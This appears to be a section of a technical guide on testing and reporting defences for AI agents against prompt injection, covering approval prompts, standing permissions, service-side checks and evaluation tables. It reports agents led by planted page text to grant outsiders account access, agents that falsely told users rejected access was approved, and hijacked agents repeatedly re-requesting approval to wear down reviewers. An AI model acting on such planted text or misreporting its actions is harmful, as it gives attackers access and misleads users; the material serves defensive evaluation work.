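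Developers can't assume that their tools bind an approval to the exact action the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, three bound the approval to the exact action, one did so partly, and four let the action change after the user approved it. Five mechanisms would also accept a used approval again in some circumstances. The audit describes default behavior, and a careful developer can close several of these gaps in a finished product.

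Binding doesn't help if the user approves the wrong action, so the display matters too. On 609 pairs of AgentDojo tasks and injections, the agent gave a false description of its next action. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time with a card that showed only that description, compared with 3% with the gateway's card. In all of that 3%, the policy allowed the action without asking. These figures assume an approver who compares the card with the task. For a simulated approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is visible, the gateway's card made no difference while the explanation was still shown. Removing the explanation cut attack success from 54% to 5%.

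A faithful display is harder to produce for computer commands than for emails, because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. Weng's prototype reads each command and lists its important effects, or marks the command "uninspectable" if it can't. On 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary tools, it let 10.0% through without a warning. It flagged the other 1,197, but 792 of these only as "uninspectable".

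On 28,798 examples of normal use, the prototype marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on its trusted list. Users who received that many uninformative prompts would probably stop reading them. A longer trusted list would reduce the number of prompts but also let more misuse through, because every command that passed without a warning used a trusted tool. Weng assumed that other software would intercept every action and protect the display, so these results cover only the part that analyses commands.

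Kodathala and colleagues also report where their own design fails. When the agent kept sending requests, the simulated approver accepted a harmful one in 45–60% of runs, even with limits on the number of requests. The approval step can't stop actions that the policy allows without approval, so a limit on each payment needs a limit on the total as well. Showing the card on a phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted display on the agent's own computer, but none of the test attacks took over that computer, which is what a separate phone is meant to protect against.

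### Language models as approvers

Some systems send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models from nine vendors in this role, giving each model the user's task and a request to approve an action. The requests included 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions that resembled attacks.

| What the model received | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
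|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The gateway's card, with the agent's explanation in a box | 98% | 16% |

Every model caught more attacks with the card (90–100% across models) than with the agent's description (13–52%). In one case, the description left out the pending email's second recipient. All 15 models approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card. These models did about equally well with or without the explanation on the card, unlike the simulated approver who believed the agent.

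The 30% is due more to the descriptions than to the models. For three of the eight types of attack, the models refused nothing because the descriptions contained no sign of the harm. One attack had the same description as a harmless request, so no approver could have told them apart.

The 16% refusal rate for harmless requests is probably higher than it would be in real use. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited placeholder text that the testers had used instead of real messages. Without those 88, the models would have refused about 2% of harmless requests. But the placeholder text can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% even if every attack refusal citing that text counted as a miss.

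Both rates are less certain than they look. The published 95% interval for the catch rate, 97% to 99%, is too narrow to apply to new attacks, because the 15 models judged the same 23 attacks four times each. The false-denial rate comes from only 11 requests, and all the refusals that didn't mention the placeholder were responses to the same request.

The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether the gateway's card would help users catch more attacks. However, the volunteers Hossain and colleagues tested did better with fuller prompts.

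A model approver also needs to know what the user authorised, because the action alone may not reveal it. *Same Action, Different Justification* (2026) uses pairs of runs that end in an identical action, with only one run properly authorised. Three model judges received only the tool's name, target and parameters. They could tell the two runs apart when those details showed the user's intent, but almost always failed when the answer depended on how much authority someone had delegated or whether the chain of approvals could be verified. In the chain cases, they usually erred by allowing the action. Tests of a model approver should therefore record what information it receives.

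### Permissions that outlast the task

A standing permission lets later actions run without a new prompt, so it can leave the agent with excess authority long after the task is done. In *From Approval to Abuse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reusable permissions in coding agents, if the user approved them, covered 56.9% of test actions in their category, well beyond what the tasks needed.

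The longer a permission lasts, the greater the risk that an injection will exploit it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that an injection makes the assistant try to send mail it shouldn't. The chance of such an attempt while the permission is active is 0.1% if the permission lasts one day and 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%, if it lasts a year. The risk for a permission "for this session" can fall anywhere between these, because some people leave a session open for weeks.

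Kodathala and colleagues' gateway lets users grant standing permissions with tight limits. When a user ticks "allow similar", later actions must match the approved one in every detail except the amount, which is capped, and free text, which is limited in length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. The permission applies to one tool in one session, has an expiry time, and limits the number of uses and the total amount. In the email assistant's case, it would allow a few more messages to the boss but none to anyone else.

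Even a narrow standing permission can increase the effect of a careless approval. In tests where the agent tried to use an approval for a new recipient, a simulated approver who accepted 30% of cards without reading them let the attack through 30% of the time without standing permissions and 70% with them. For a more attentive simulated approver, the rate fell from 20% without standing permissions to zero with them. Both results rest on assumed error rates, but they suggest that the benefit of standing permissions depends heavily on how carefully people read the first prompt.

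An expiry time protects the user only if the system checks it when the action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studies agents that make lasting changes using authority that was valid earlier in the run. For example, a user might allow an email at 9:00 and withdraw permission at 9:05, while the email is still queued. If the system checked permission only when the email joined the queue, the email would still go out.

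### When the agent gives the approval

A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another. In an example Norm Hardy published in 1988, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file, and users could choose where the compiler saved its output. When a user chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no permission to change it.

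A browser agent can make the same mistake when it uses the authority of the user's signed-in session to act on a target supplied by a web page that someone else wrote. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this with two actions that give an outsider continuing access to an account. The agent either approves another application's request for access or registers a webhook, an address to which the service will send the account's future billing events. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5.

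Hossen used four test conditions. In the attack condition, the user's task didn't authorise the action, but a page the agent read contained a request for it. In the authorised condition, the task named the action and its details. In the near-miss condition, the task authorised access to one account, but the page contained a request for access to another. In the benign condition, neither the task nor the page included a request for such an action. Some runs had no defence, and others had a check at the service that receives the request.

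| Condition | Check at the service | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | Completed in 73 of 73 runs |
| Attack | Yes | Rejected in 70 of 70 runs |
| Authorised | Yes | Completed in 73 of 73 runs |
| Near-miss, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Requested in 5 of 5 runs, rejected each time |
| Near-miss, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Never requested in 8 runs |
| Benign | Some runs | Never requested in 92 runs |

In the undefended attacks, the agent pressed the approval button and no person saw the request. The approval came from a valid session, so the service couldn't distinguish it from one given by the account holder. Counting approvals in the service's records would therefore not have revealed the problem.

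The 73 successes come from two scenarios with one planted text each, on a server that Hossen ran, with no login step or request to re-enter a password, so they don't mean that every such attack works. On another version of the pages, success ranged from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10, depending on the model and the text.

Hossen also tried telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access. With this instruction, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded, and 1 of 10 authorised tasks failed. On pages whose labels showed which content was untrusted, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded with the same instruction, so an evaluator who tested only those pages would have greatly overestimated the protection.

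### Checking the request at the service

Hossen's check compares each request with what the user's task authorised. Before the agent opens any page, the service receives a list of authorised details, such as the application and account for an access request or the exact address for a webhook. The service completes a request only if it matches the list. A task that asks only for a summary has an empty list, so the service rejects every such request.

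The service rejected all 103 requests the agents sent in the 70 attack runs. The check doesn't make the agent any harder to mislead, though, and the agents often tried again after a rejection.

That result follows from the design once the list is correct, and a service that rejected everything would have done just as well. The authorised and near-miss runs are more informative because they show that the check allows what the user asked for and can reject a request that differs only in the account. However, only the five runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 tested the near-miss case, so the evidence for it is limited.

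The check requires a good deal from the service:

- It has to recognise that an agent is using the session.
- It needs the list of authorised details through a channel that web pages can't write to.
- It must compare every detail that matters. Hossen's version didn't compare the level of access with the task, and the paper says a real one must.
- It has to cover every other route to the same effect, since an attacker could direct the agent to an unprotected one.

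A company that runs agents on its own applications can arrange all this, but someone using an agent on another company's website depends on that company to do it.

Producing the list would also be harder in practice than in Hossen's tests, where the software recognised only two forms of task and Hossen supplied the list directly in some runs. Software that handled any wording would sometimes block an action the user wanted or permit one the user didn't want. A vague task such as "finish the setup" authorises no particular address, so the service would reject a legitimate webhook until the user named its address.

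A rejected attack can still reach the user through the agent's report. In 49 of the 53 rejected attempts to approve an access request, the agent advised the user in its final answer to approve it. In two others, it wrongly claimed the access had been approved. A user who followed the advice would give the outsider access with a genuine approval. The service should therefore tell the user directly what it rejected.

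*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) applies the same idea to ordinary tool permissions and offers a way to test them. The test records one request from the agent, then submits it under broad authority and again under authority limited to the task, restoring the starting state each time. Because the request is the same, any difference in the result must come from the permissions.

The test used five small language models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. After reading planted text, the models chose 2,054 actions that their tasks didn't authorise. Of these, 1,649 ran under broad authority and none ran under task-limited authority. The other 405 failed even under broad authority, for reasons unrelated to permissions, so counting all 2,054 as prevented by the limits would overstate their effect by about a quarter.

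The limits also blocked none of the 2,463 tool requests that the tasks authorised. But Hagverdiyev wrote each task's permissions by hand, and points out that zero harmful actions is the expected result of correct enforcement. Such permissions can't catch misuse of an authorised action. In an early trial, for example, the agent made a legitimate payment twice.

### Testing an approval system

An evaluation needs all four of Hossen's conditions. For the email assistant, they might be:

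| Case | User's task | What an incoming invitation asks for | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Send today's schedule to the boss at a stated address | Nothing | The assistant sends it |
| Near-miss | Send today's schedule to the boss at a stated address | Sending it to a different address | Nothing goes to the different address |
| Benign | Summarise today's schedule | Nothing | No email and no prompt |
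| Attack | Summarise today's schedule | Sending an email | No email |

Each near-miss case should change one detail, such as the recipient, the attachment or the account. The test texts shouldn't contain labels that identify the attacker. For every run, the evaluator records which action the agent requested, whether a confirmation prompt appeared, who answered it and what the system then did. These records distinguish runs where the agent resisted and made no request from runs where the permissions worked and its request was rejected.

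To measure excess authority, the evaluator can submit test actions directly to the permission system, without the agent's language model:

1. Write down the actions each task needs and a fixed list of test actions. Include the needed action, versions of it with one detail changed, other uses of the same tool, actions with other tools and some short sequences.
2. Make a copy of the system that can't affect anything outside it. Try every test action, restoring the starting state each time. Those that run without a prompt make up A.
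3. Approve the needed action through the normal prompt, and save the system's state before the action runs.
4. Try every test action again, restoring the saved state each time. Otherwise, one test could use up a single-use approval before the next. Those that run now make up A′.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each option on the prompt, such as "allow once", "allow for this session" and "always allow".

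If fixed rules decide what runs, one attempt per action is enough, and adding different actions to the list is more useful than repeating the same ones. If a language model decides, the same action may run on one attempt and prompt the user on the next, so each action needs several attempts.

Checks of expiry and revocation use the same list:

| What the evaluator does | What should happen |
|---|---|
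| Repeats the approved action after it has run once | A single-use approval no longer works |
| Tries the action just before and just after the expiry time | It runs before and prompts the user after |
| Starts a new session or a different task | A permission limited to the old one no longer applies |
| Puts an action in a queue, then revokes the permission | The action doesn't run |
| Revokes the permission and restarts the system | The agent still has to ask |

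After revocation, the agent's authority should return to A, so the evaluator should try the whole list again. Revoking the agent's permission may not remove access the agent has already given to others. An outside application or a webhook, for example, can keep receiving data after the agent has stopped, so the evaluator has to remove that access separately and confirm that no more data gets out.

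## Writing the evaluation report

Someone deciding whether to use the email assistant needs the results of all these tests on one page, with a count and a 95% interval for every rate. Published reports rarely give even the counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

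### The reporting table

The last column describes an invented trial of 1,000 tasks with 10 tool outputs each. Ten of the 10,000 outputs carried an injection. Without a guard, the assistant completed every task.

| Row | What to state | Email assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| System and versions | Agent model, guard and tools; who ran the test | Agent model 4.2, guard 2.1, mail and calendar tools of 1 October; tested by the owner |
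| Attacker | What the attacker controls and knows; number of attempts | Writes emails and invitations, knows nothing about the guard, one attempt each |
| Policy after a flag | What happens to flagged text, and after a timeout | The system drops the text in both cases |
| Threshold | The value and the data used to choose it | 0.80, set for 1% false positives on 2,000 other outputs, then frozen |
| False blocks | Benign outputs flagged; tasks blocked | 100 of 9,990 outputs (1.0%, 0.8–1.2%); 96 of 1,000 tasks (9.6%, 8–12%) |
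| Misses | Injected outputs missed; attacks that did harm | 2 of 10 missed (20%, 3–56%); 0 of 10 leaked mail (at most 26%) |
| Shifts | Misses for each kind of new attack | New wording: 30 of 100 (30%, 21–40%); spreadsheets: 55 of 100 (55%, 45–65%); adaptive attacker: not tested |
| Delay | Added time per completed task; timeouts | Median 0.6 s, 95th percentile 1.5 s over 904 tasks; 0 timeouts in 10,000 checks (at most 0.03%) |
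| Confirmations | Prompts, harmful requests approved, legitimate requests denied | None under this policy |
| Excess authority | Test actions an approval permits without need | None, since the user approves nothing |

One dropped output stops a task in this trial, so a false-positive rate of 1% blocks nearly 10% of tasks (1 − 0.99^10).

Ten injections in 10,000 outputs may be realistic, but ten is far too few to measure the guard's miss rate. An interval of 3% to 56% is consistent with both a good guard and a poor one. If the evaluator planted 200 injections in a separate run and the guard missed 40, the interval would narrow to 15–26%.

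Each count also has to use the same unit as the rate. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counts harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Claude 2 answered each prompt five times, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

The policy row affects what else the evaluator can measure. *PIArena* (2026) compares several defences on the same data but does not report task completion under attack for the detectors, because a flagged input produces no response.

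Official guidance covers some of this. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state their purpose, method, system settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, and to withhold details that would help attackers. A public report can therefore describe the attacks by source, goal and position without printing them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute (NIST), introduces the institute's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks. A July document by NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI bodies, excludes adversarial tests and agent tests from its scope.

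### Asking the user instead

If the assistant shows the user each flagged text and asks whether to read it, the same trial produces 108 requests, 100 about harmless texts and 8 about injections. If users approve all the harmless texts and a quarter of the injections, the assistant completes every task. But four injections now reach it, two that the guard missed and two that users approved.

The last column adds a standing permission, which users grant by clicking a button labelled "always allow calendar text". It assumes that every user clicked the button before the trial and that half of the flagged texts of each kind came from the calendar.

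| | Drop flagged text | Ask each time | Ask, with calendar always allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks blocked | 96 of 1,000 (8–12%) | 0 of 1,000 (at most 0.3%) | 0 of 1,000 (at most 0.3%) |
| Prompts | 0 | 108 | 54 |
| Injections that reach the agent | 2 of 10 (3–56%) | 4 of 10 (12–74%) | 7 of 10 (35–93%) |
| Excess authority | None | 0 of 20 test texts | 7 of 20 test texts |

For the authority row, the user approves one calendar text that the task needs. The evaluator then tries 20 flagged texts, eight of them in the calendar, including the approved one. "Allow once" admits only the approved text, while "always allow" admits all eight calendar texts. This row has no interval because the 20 texts are a fixed list, not a sample.

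The standing permission halves the number of prompts, but it also lets four flagged injections reach the agent without asking the user. Users approve one of the other four flagged injections, and the guard misses two more, so seven reach the agent in total. A report that listed only prompts and blocked tasks would make the standing permission look like an improvement with no downside.

The intervals for dropping and asking overlap, but with the same guard, asking lets through at least as many injections as dropping, because users can only readmit texts that the system would otherwise drop. The owner has to decide whether completing 96 more tasks is worth the risk of letting more injections through, which depends partly on how often the agent follows the injections it reads.

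### Comparing configurations on the same tasks

The evaluator tests four configurations: no guard, the guard alone, the guard with confirmation, and fixed permission rules. For a fair comparison, only the defence changes between runs.

The run with no guard also shows whether the attacks work. If none succeed there, the test can't show that any defence helps.

The evaluator can start the confirmation runs without human participants, by running them once with every prompt approved and once with every prompt denied. In the invented trial, all 10 injections would reach the agent if every prompt were approved, and two would if every prompt were denied. Results with real users would fall somewhere between.

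Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar published such a comparison, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, in November 2026. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks with 12 tools. One defence marked untrusted text and used the same model as a detector. Others were fixed rules in ordinary software, ranging from a list of allowed tools to permissions limited to what each task needed. They tested each defence on each model with 156 attacks and 78 attack-free runs.

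| Defence | 1.5B: attacks that succeeded | 1.5B: tasks completed | 7B: attacks that succeeded | 7B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% (58–73) | 50% (39–61) | 86% (80–90) | 99% (93–100) |
| Marking and detector | 10% (6–15) | 37% (27–48) | 0% (0–2) | 100% (95–100) |
| List of allowed tools | 42% (34–50) | 78% (68–86) | 67% (59–74) | 99% (93–100) |
| Task-limited permissions | 1% (0–5) | 71% (60–79) | 8% (4–13) | 99% (93–100) |
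| Permissions, marking and detector | 0% (0–2) | 44% (33–55) | 0% (0–2) | 100% (95–100) |

The detector did very well with the larger model, but the attacks were fixed and nobody tried to evade it. The smaller model completed fewer tasks with the detector than without it, though the intervals overlap. Permission rules raised the smaller model's task completion from 50% to 71%, because they blocked the unauthorised calls it often made on its own.

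The only attacks that got past the task-limited permissions asked for a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. With the larger model, 12 attacks got through, all on that one task, so the 4–13% interval is too narrow for new tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues resampled whole tasks for an attacker who picks the best type of attack, and the interval widened to 0–23%. The permissions also matched the list of authorised actions used for scoring, which partly guaranteed low attack success.

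### Simulated reviewers

No human reviewer took part in those runs. Aljumaily and colleagues studied confirmation only in a separate simulation, where a formula gives the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful request:

chance of catching = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

L is the average number of harmless requests per task and represents fatigue, while k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and earlier requests. At L = 0.6, the simulated reviewer catches 74% of harmful requests at first and 36% after ten earlier ones. All the numbers in the formula are assumptions, and the starting value of 90% may be far too high for someone busy with other work, since the professional testers in Anthropic's study denied only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

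In the simulation, a fully hijacked agent with no fixed rules kept sending requests until the reviewer approved a severe action, and it succeeded every time. Even without reviewer fatigue, it succeeded in 92.6% of runs. Automatically denying every request after the second cut the success rate to 37.4%, and denying every request after the first cut it to 17.3%. With task-limited permissions alone, the hijacked agent's attacks succeeded in 23.1% of runs. Adding the reviewer behind those permissions reduced that to 8.7%.

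Whatever the exact formula, a reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes will eventually approve a repeated request by mistake. The percentages depend on the formula, which nobody has compared with real people. The simulation also assumed that repeated attempts wear down a detector, and predicted that persistent attackers would always get past it. The runs with the larger model didn't support this, although the attacks in those runs didn't adapt.

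*ASPI* (2026) uses another kind of simulated user, a language model that answers an agent's questions. Three people checked 200 of its answers and judged over 99% reliable. This shows that the answers were suitable, but it doesn't show whether the model notices attacks as often as a person would.

A report that uses a simulated reviewer should print "simulated" in the confirmations row, give the formula or prompt used for the simulation, and repeat the results for a much less attentive reviewer. At a catch rate of 13.6%, about seven of the eight flagged injections in the invented trial would get past the user. Adding the two that the guard didn't flag, about nine of the ten would reach the agent.

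### Counting how often the agent must ask

Even an accurate reviewer has limited time. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, proposed two measures of how much an agent depends on people in February 2026. One is the total number of approval requests in the tasks that the agent completes. The other is the share of all tasks that it completes with at most k requests per task:

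completion at k = tasks completed with no more than k requests / all tasks

They tested agents on AgentDojo whose software tracks which data comes from untrusted sources. An agent needs approval only when such data might have influenced an important action or when private data might reach the wrong person. FIDES and Prudentia can also keep untrusted text hidden from the model that plans the work, and Prudentia's model knows the rules and plans around them. The results for GPT-5, averaged over five runs, were:

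| Agent | Completed with no requests | Completed with any number of requests | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Asks only when the rules require it | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Kolluri and colleagues counted requests in runs without attacks. They assumed that people would approve all of these requests and stop every harmful action, so their measures don't show how well people review requests. The total covers only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by completing fewer. The completion rate therefore has to appear beside it.

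A low number of confirmation requests can also mean that each approval permits more. In one example, a harmless email lists ten tasks. The user can approve each action separately, or endorse the email once and let the agent do all ten. If the email contained an injection, one careless endorsement could let every later action proceed without further approval. The report should therefore show excess authority next to the number of requests.

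### Setting limits before seeing the results

An evaluator who sees the results before setting a limit can always choose one that the system meets. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes pre-registration, the practice of writing limits down in advance, as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a study on another subject, the researchers applied it strictly. Before each experiment, they stored their criteria and the exact claim that each outcome would justify. All three tests in the first stage failed, and the researchers did not change the thresholds.

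If a report limits how much task completion a defence may lose, the worse end of the interval should fall within that limit. Aljumaily and colleagues decided in advance that a defence could reduce task completion by at most 10 percentage points. With the smaller model, permissions plus the detector reduced it by 6 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 21 to a gain of 9, so the combination didn't pass. They also disclosed that they had run 78 attack-free tasks per defence instead of the planned 104.

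For the invented trial, with flagged text dropped, the owner might have set these limits:

| Measure | Limit at 95% confidence | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks blocked | Below 5% | 8–12% | Fails |
| Injections missed | Below 30% | 3–56% | Undecided |
| Attacks that leak mail | Below 1% | At most 26% | Undecided |
| Added delay, 95th percentile | Below 3 s | 1.5 s | Passes, if its interval also stays below 3 s |

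"Undecided" means the test was too small. Kaur calculates that 299 independent attacks without a leak would be enough to rule out a leak rate of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. An attack that adapts after each attempt counts as one trial, however many messages it contains. For rarer harms, testing alone may never be enough, and the owner needs other evidence, such as permissions that make the harm impossible.

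Evaluators can decide how much evidence to require by comparing how bad each mistake would be. In Kaur's method, if deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the system seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the test has to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If a safe system has a harm rate of 0.5% and an unsafe one has a rate of 1%, this takes 915 independent tests with no harm.

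A single combined limit would hide the trade-offs. In the invented trial, the guard classifies 9,898 of the 10,000 outputs correctly, an accuracy of 99.0%. A guard that never flags anything would stop no attacks but would classify 9,990 correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%.

The report also needs to give task completion, because attack success alone doesn't show how well the agent still works. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time with each of two defences, but the agent completed 40% of tasks with one and 90% with the other. In *VeriGrey* (2026), an injection detector reduced task completion from 85.0% to 50.4% even when there was no attack.

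### When to test again

The results apply only to the versions in the first row of the report. Each change affects particular rows:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Guard version | False blocks, misses, shifts, delay and confirmations |
| Threshold | The same rows, using saved guard scores where possible |
| Agent model | Attack success, tasks completed and delay, with the guard on and off |
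| New tool or output format | False blocks, misses and delay on the new text; authority |
| Policy after a flag | Tasks blocked, attack success, delay and confirmations |
| Confirmation text or buttons | Confirmations and excess authority |
| Permission rules | Attack success, tasks completed, confirmations and authority |
| New type of attack | Shifts |

People may overlook a change of agent model because the guard stays the same. *Masked Erosion* (2026) tested one set of safeguards with several models. Harm occurred in none of 40 runs with Qwen3-30B but in 7 of 40 with the smaller Qwen3-8B. In Aljumaily and colleagues' test, a warning in the agent's prompt cut the share of attacks the agent followed from 86% to 55% with a larger model, but only from 67% to 65% with a smaller one.

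The acceptance limits should stay fixed across these tests. If the owner changes one, the new report should show the old limit and the reason for the change.

### Four claims rewritten

A report can contain a correct table and still make claims that go beyond it. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a publication on statistics for AI evaluation, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance. These claims come from an imagined summary of the email assistant's trial:

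| Claim | What the trial measured |
|---|---|
| "The guard stops 80% of prompt injections." | The guard flagged 8 of 10 injected outputs (80%, 44–97%). The attackers knew nothing about the guard and made one attempt each. |
| "Only 1% of legitimate work is affected." | The guard flagged 1.0% of benign outputs (100 of 9,990). Dropping them blocked 9.6% of tasks (96 of 1,000, 8–12%). |
| "Users approve every risky step, so they stay in control." | Users saw 8 of the 10 injected texts and denied 6 of those 8 (75%, 35–97%). Four injections reached the agent. |
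| "No confidential mail leaked, so the assistant is safe." | None of 10 attacks leaked mail. At 95% confidence, the leak rate for similar attacks could be as high as 26%. Nobody tested an adaptive attacker. |

The second claim confuses outputs with tasks. The third assumes that confirmation prompts cover every injection and that users always deny the harmful ones. The last is the hardest to support, because even a much larger test would cover only one version of the assistant and the attacks the evaluator tried.
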